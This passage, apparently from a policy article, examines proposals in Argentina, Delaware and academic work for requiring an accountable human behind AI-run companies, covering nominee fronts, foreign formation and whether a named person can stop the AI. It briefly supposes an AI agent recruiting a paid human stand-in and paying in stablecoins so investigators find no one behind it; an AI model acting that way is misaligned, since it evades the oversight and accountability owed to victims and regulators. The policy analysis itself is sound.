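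The government has since made concessions on human responsibility. In June the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the new companies in the Senate, saying there was no reason to think they would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). In August Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the Senate committee studying the bill, objected that nobody would answer for any harm the companies caused (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026).

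Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate, then announced a change that would rule out fully automated companies. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that a human or a legal entity would have to take responsibility for each company. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said that the management body should include at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems. If a legal entity is enough, a second company could take responsibility for the first, and investigators would still have to find out who was behind the second.

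In late August the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, lists the identification of real owners among its subjects and calls for identifiable human beings to bear responsibility.

### Three proposals for a human behind the AI

The researchers Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed stricter rules. They would create the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans own and AI agents run. The owners would enter the company in a registry under their own names, and its agents would attach a digital certificate to every act, such as a payment or a contract. A hotel with a complaint about a booking could use the certificate to find the A-corp, and the registry to find its owners.

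This would establish thin identity, meaning the link to a human. The A-corp is also meant to help with thick identity, because a court could fine or dissolve the company without first sorting its AI systems into separate agents. The company's agents would have a reason to keep its certificate from unreliable systems, whose mistakes could cost the company its money.

The A-corp would make the honest hotel trader easy to find, because all 1,000 agents would carry the same certificate. A dishonest trader could form 40 A-corps and register a different friend as the owner of each. Agents could also act without a certificate, so the scheme depends on banks and merchants refusing to deal with agents that don't have one.

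Hoel and Aguirre call for a human with real control, along with a registry of AI agents. Real control differs from ownership, since a founder could hold every share of an A-corp and still be unable to change or stop its AI. A registry of agents could also cover an agent that works through someone's personal account rather than a company. But agents are easy to copy, so a registry that listed every copy would quickly become unmanageable. Registering operators, with each registration covering many agents, would be more practical.

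Andres Knobel of Tax Justice Network proposes that every company have at least one human whose identity is checked in person, because fraudsters have already used fake documents and deepfake video to pass remote checks. This would inconvenience honest founders who live far from the registry and end the fully remote incorporation that some countries offer. Knobel also wants registers to include whoever benefits from the company, so that finding the owner doesn't depend on this person alone.

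| Proposal | Which human it requires | What that person must have |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's draft | A representative of the member | Contact details on file |
| Argentina's DAO form, as proposed in May | A legal representative and a promoter | Authority to sign, and liability for obligations at formation |
| A-corp | The owners | A registered stake |
| Hoel and Aguirre | A controller | Real control |
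| Knobel | At least one person | An identity checked in person |

### What if the human is paid to be there?

The most serious objection to all of these rules is that an owner can pay somebody else to be the named human. Owners of ordinary companies already use nominees this way, and an in-person identity check would not stop them.

Argentina's preliminary draft addresses this most directly by banning hidden shareholders and people who lend their names, and making both liable without limit if the company cannot pay. This should discourage a wealthy lawyer from acting as a nominee shareholder, but it is less effective against someone with little to lose.

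Suppose a man with £20,000 in savings agrees to be the named owner of an AI-run company for £2,000 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that the company will fail and leave him with a £500,000 debt. He can lose only his savings, so his expected loss is £400 a year (2% of £20,000), which is less than the fee. If he could pay the whole debt, his expected loss would be £10,000 a year, and the fee would be far too low.

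The arrangement becomes more attractive if he lends his name to 50 such companies. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 64%:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

His expected loss is then about £12,700, while his fees come to £100,000. Unlimited liability would deter him only if it came with a realistic threat of prison, or if the law limited how many companies one person could front. Such a limit would be easy to enforce if the register were searchable by person, but it would also restrict some people who genuinely own many companies.

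Delaware's draft deals with debts differently, by requiring the member to keep the AIC adequately funded. Creditors can enforce that obligation, so they do not have to depend on a human front's savings. But the draft does not prevent a paid human from being an obstacle to tracing. The representative acts for the member by design and needs no stake in the business, so hiring a stranger would be lawful. The registered agent must follow any identity verification rules the Secretary of State makes, but these checks would show only that the stranger exists.

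An A-corp's certificate could prove which company made a payment, but the registry, like an ordinary ownership register, could still list a nominee as the company's owner. Knobel's answer is the benefit test, which traces the money past the nominee once the real owner collects the profits.

A rule requiring the named person to have real control of the agent would disqualify a paid stand-in, but someone would have to test for that control. An inspector could ask the named person to pause the agent or change its spending limit on the spot. Someone who had to phone for instructions would fail. A better-prepared stand-in could borrow the password for the day, so the inspector would also need to check who had used it over the previous months.

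Requiring a named human is arguably useful even if that person is a stand-in, because the police can question them, and whoever hired them has usually left messages, payments or a signed agreement. But if an AI agent recruited the stand-in by email and paid in stablecoins, the stand-in might honestly know of no other person. Investigators would then have to trace the agent's wallet and computing bills, as if no one had been named. Probably no rule about named humans could prevent this, though one that made stand-ins scarcer would make it less common.

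### What about companies formed abroad?

A country can require its own companies to have a named human behind them, but an owner can form a company in another country instead. LoPucki thought this would defeat almost any national rule, because a company can move faster than governments can agree on a common rule.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use the same danger to argue for a new legal form at home, where officials can watch what happens. According to The Next Web, Milei similarly replied to critics that a defined category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because regulators would know what they were dealing with. Both arguments are plausible for businesses that want contracts, investors and access to courts, since these businesses might accept disclosure in return for limited liability. Milei cites a 2023 American ruling that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which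 would make its members personally liable for its debts. Such members have a strong reason to want a recognised company.

The argument does not work for people whose main aim is to hide, because they gain little from Delaware's sandbox if they can form an unsupervised company elsewhere. The risk of losing business abroad is also not a good reason for Delaware to leave owners' names off the application form. If every jurisdiction declined to ask for useful information because a rival might not ask for it, nobody would collect it.

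A better approach is to tie the disclosure duty to what a foreign company does in the country. Britain already does this for foreign companies that own land there, and the EU will do so more widely from July 2027. A country could also require AI-run companies to name a human before they open an account or win a public contract. Britain's experience suggests that such a duty can deter some buyers, but that many companies that register will still have no visible owner.

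An AI-run company that sells software online, takes payment in stablecoins and rents servers through a reseller might never trigger such a rule. The remaining option is for businesses it cannot easily avoid, such as exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money, to refuse customers who do not identify a human. This would not reveal the owner of a company that never cashed out, and no national rule on company formation solves that problem.

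### What if the named human cannot steer the AI?

A named human might be honest and own the whole company but still have little influence over what it does. If each of the hotel trader's 1,000 agents made 20 decisions an hour, reviewing one hour's decisions at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. The trader could set limits and stop the agents, but could not approve each booking.

Critics of Argentina's plan see this as a reason not to create such companies at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable human would open the gap in liability that company law is supposed to close. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The Next Web reports that the critics also doubt a promoter's unlimited liability will mean much once a company makes decisions that nobody fully understands.

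Supporters can reply that the owner of an engineering firm does not need to understand engineering, as long as they can replace its directors. By this standard, the named human needs the power to limit, replace or stop the AI. That power is much easier to provide than the ability to predict what the AI will do.

Delaware's draft takes roughly this view. The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to shut the agent down. The member can change the agent's training and abilities or dissolve the company, and must run the business itself for up to 30 days if the company loses its AI manager. These powers belong to the member, which during the trial is another company. The representative, the only human the draft requires, does not have to know how to use them.

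The draft also limits how much the member can lose. If an adequately funded AIC has $100,000 and causes $1 million of damage, its victims can normally claim only what the AIC has. The member becomes personally liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. This protects a member who could not have foreseen the harm, but leaves victims with most of the loss unless the Secretary of State sets a high minimum for the AIC's capital.

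Bullrich's proposed change in Argentina comes closest to requiring somebody who can control the automated systems, because the person or entity responsible would need the competence to do so. It would exclude a nominee who knows nothing about the systems, and also the non-technical founder in Knobel's example, who would have to hire an expert. The expert could then be the right person to call in an emergency while the founder remained the beneficial owner, so the company would need to register both and record which of them could stop the AI and which was entitled to its money.
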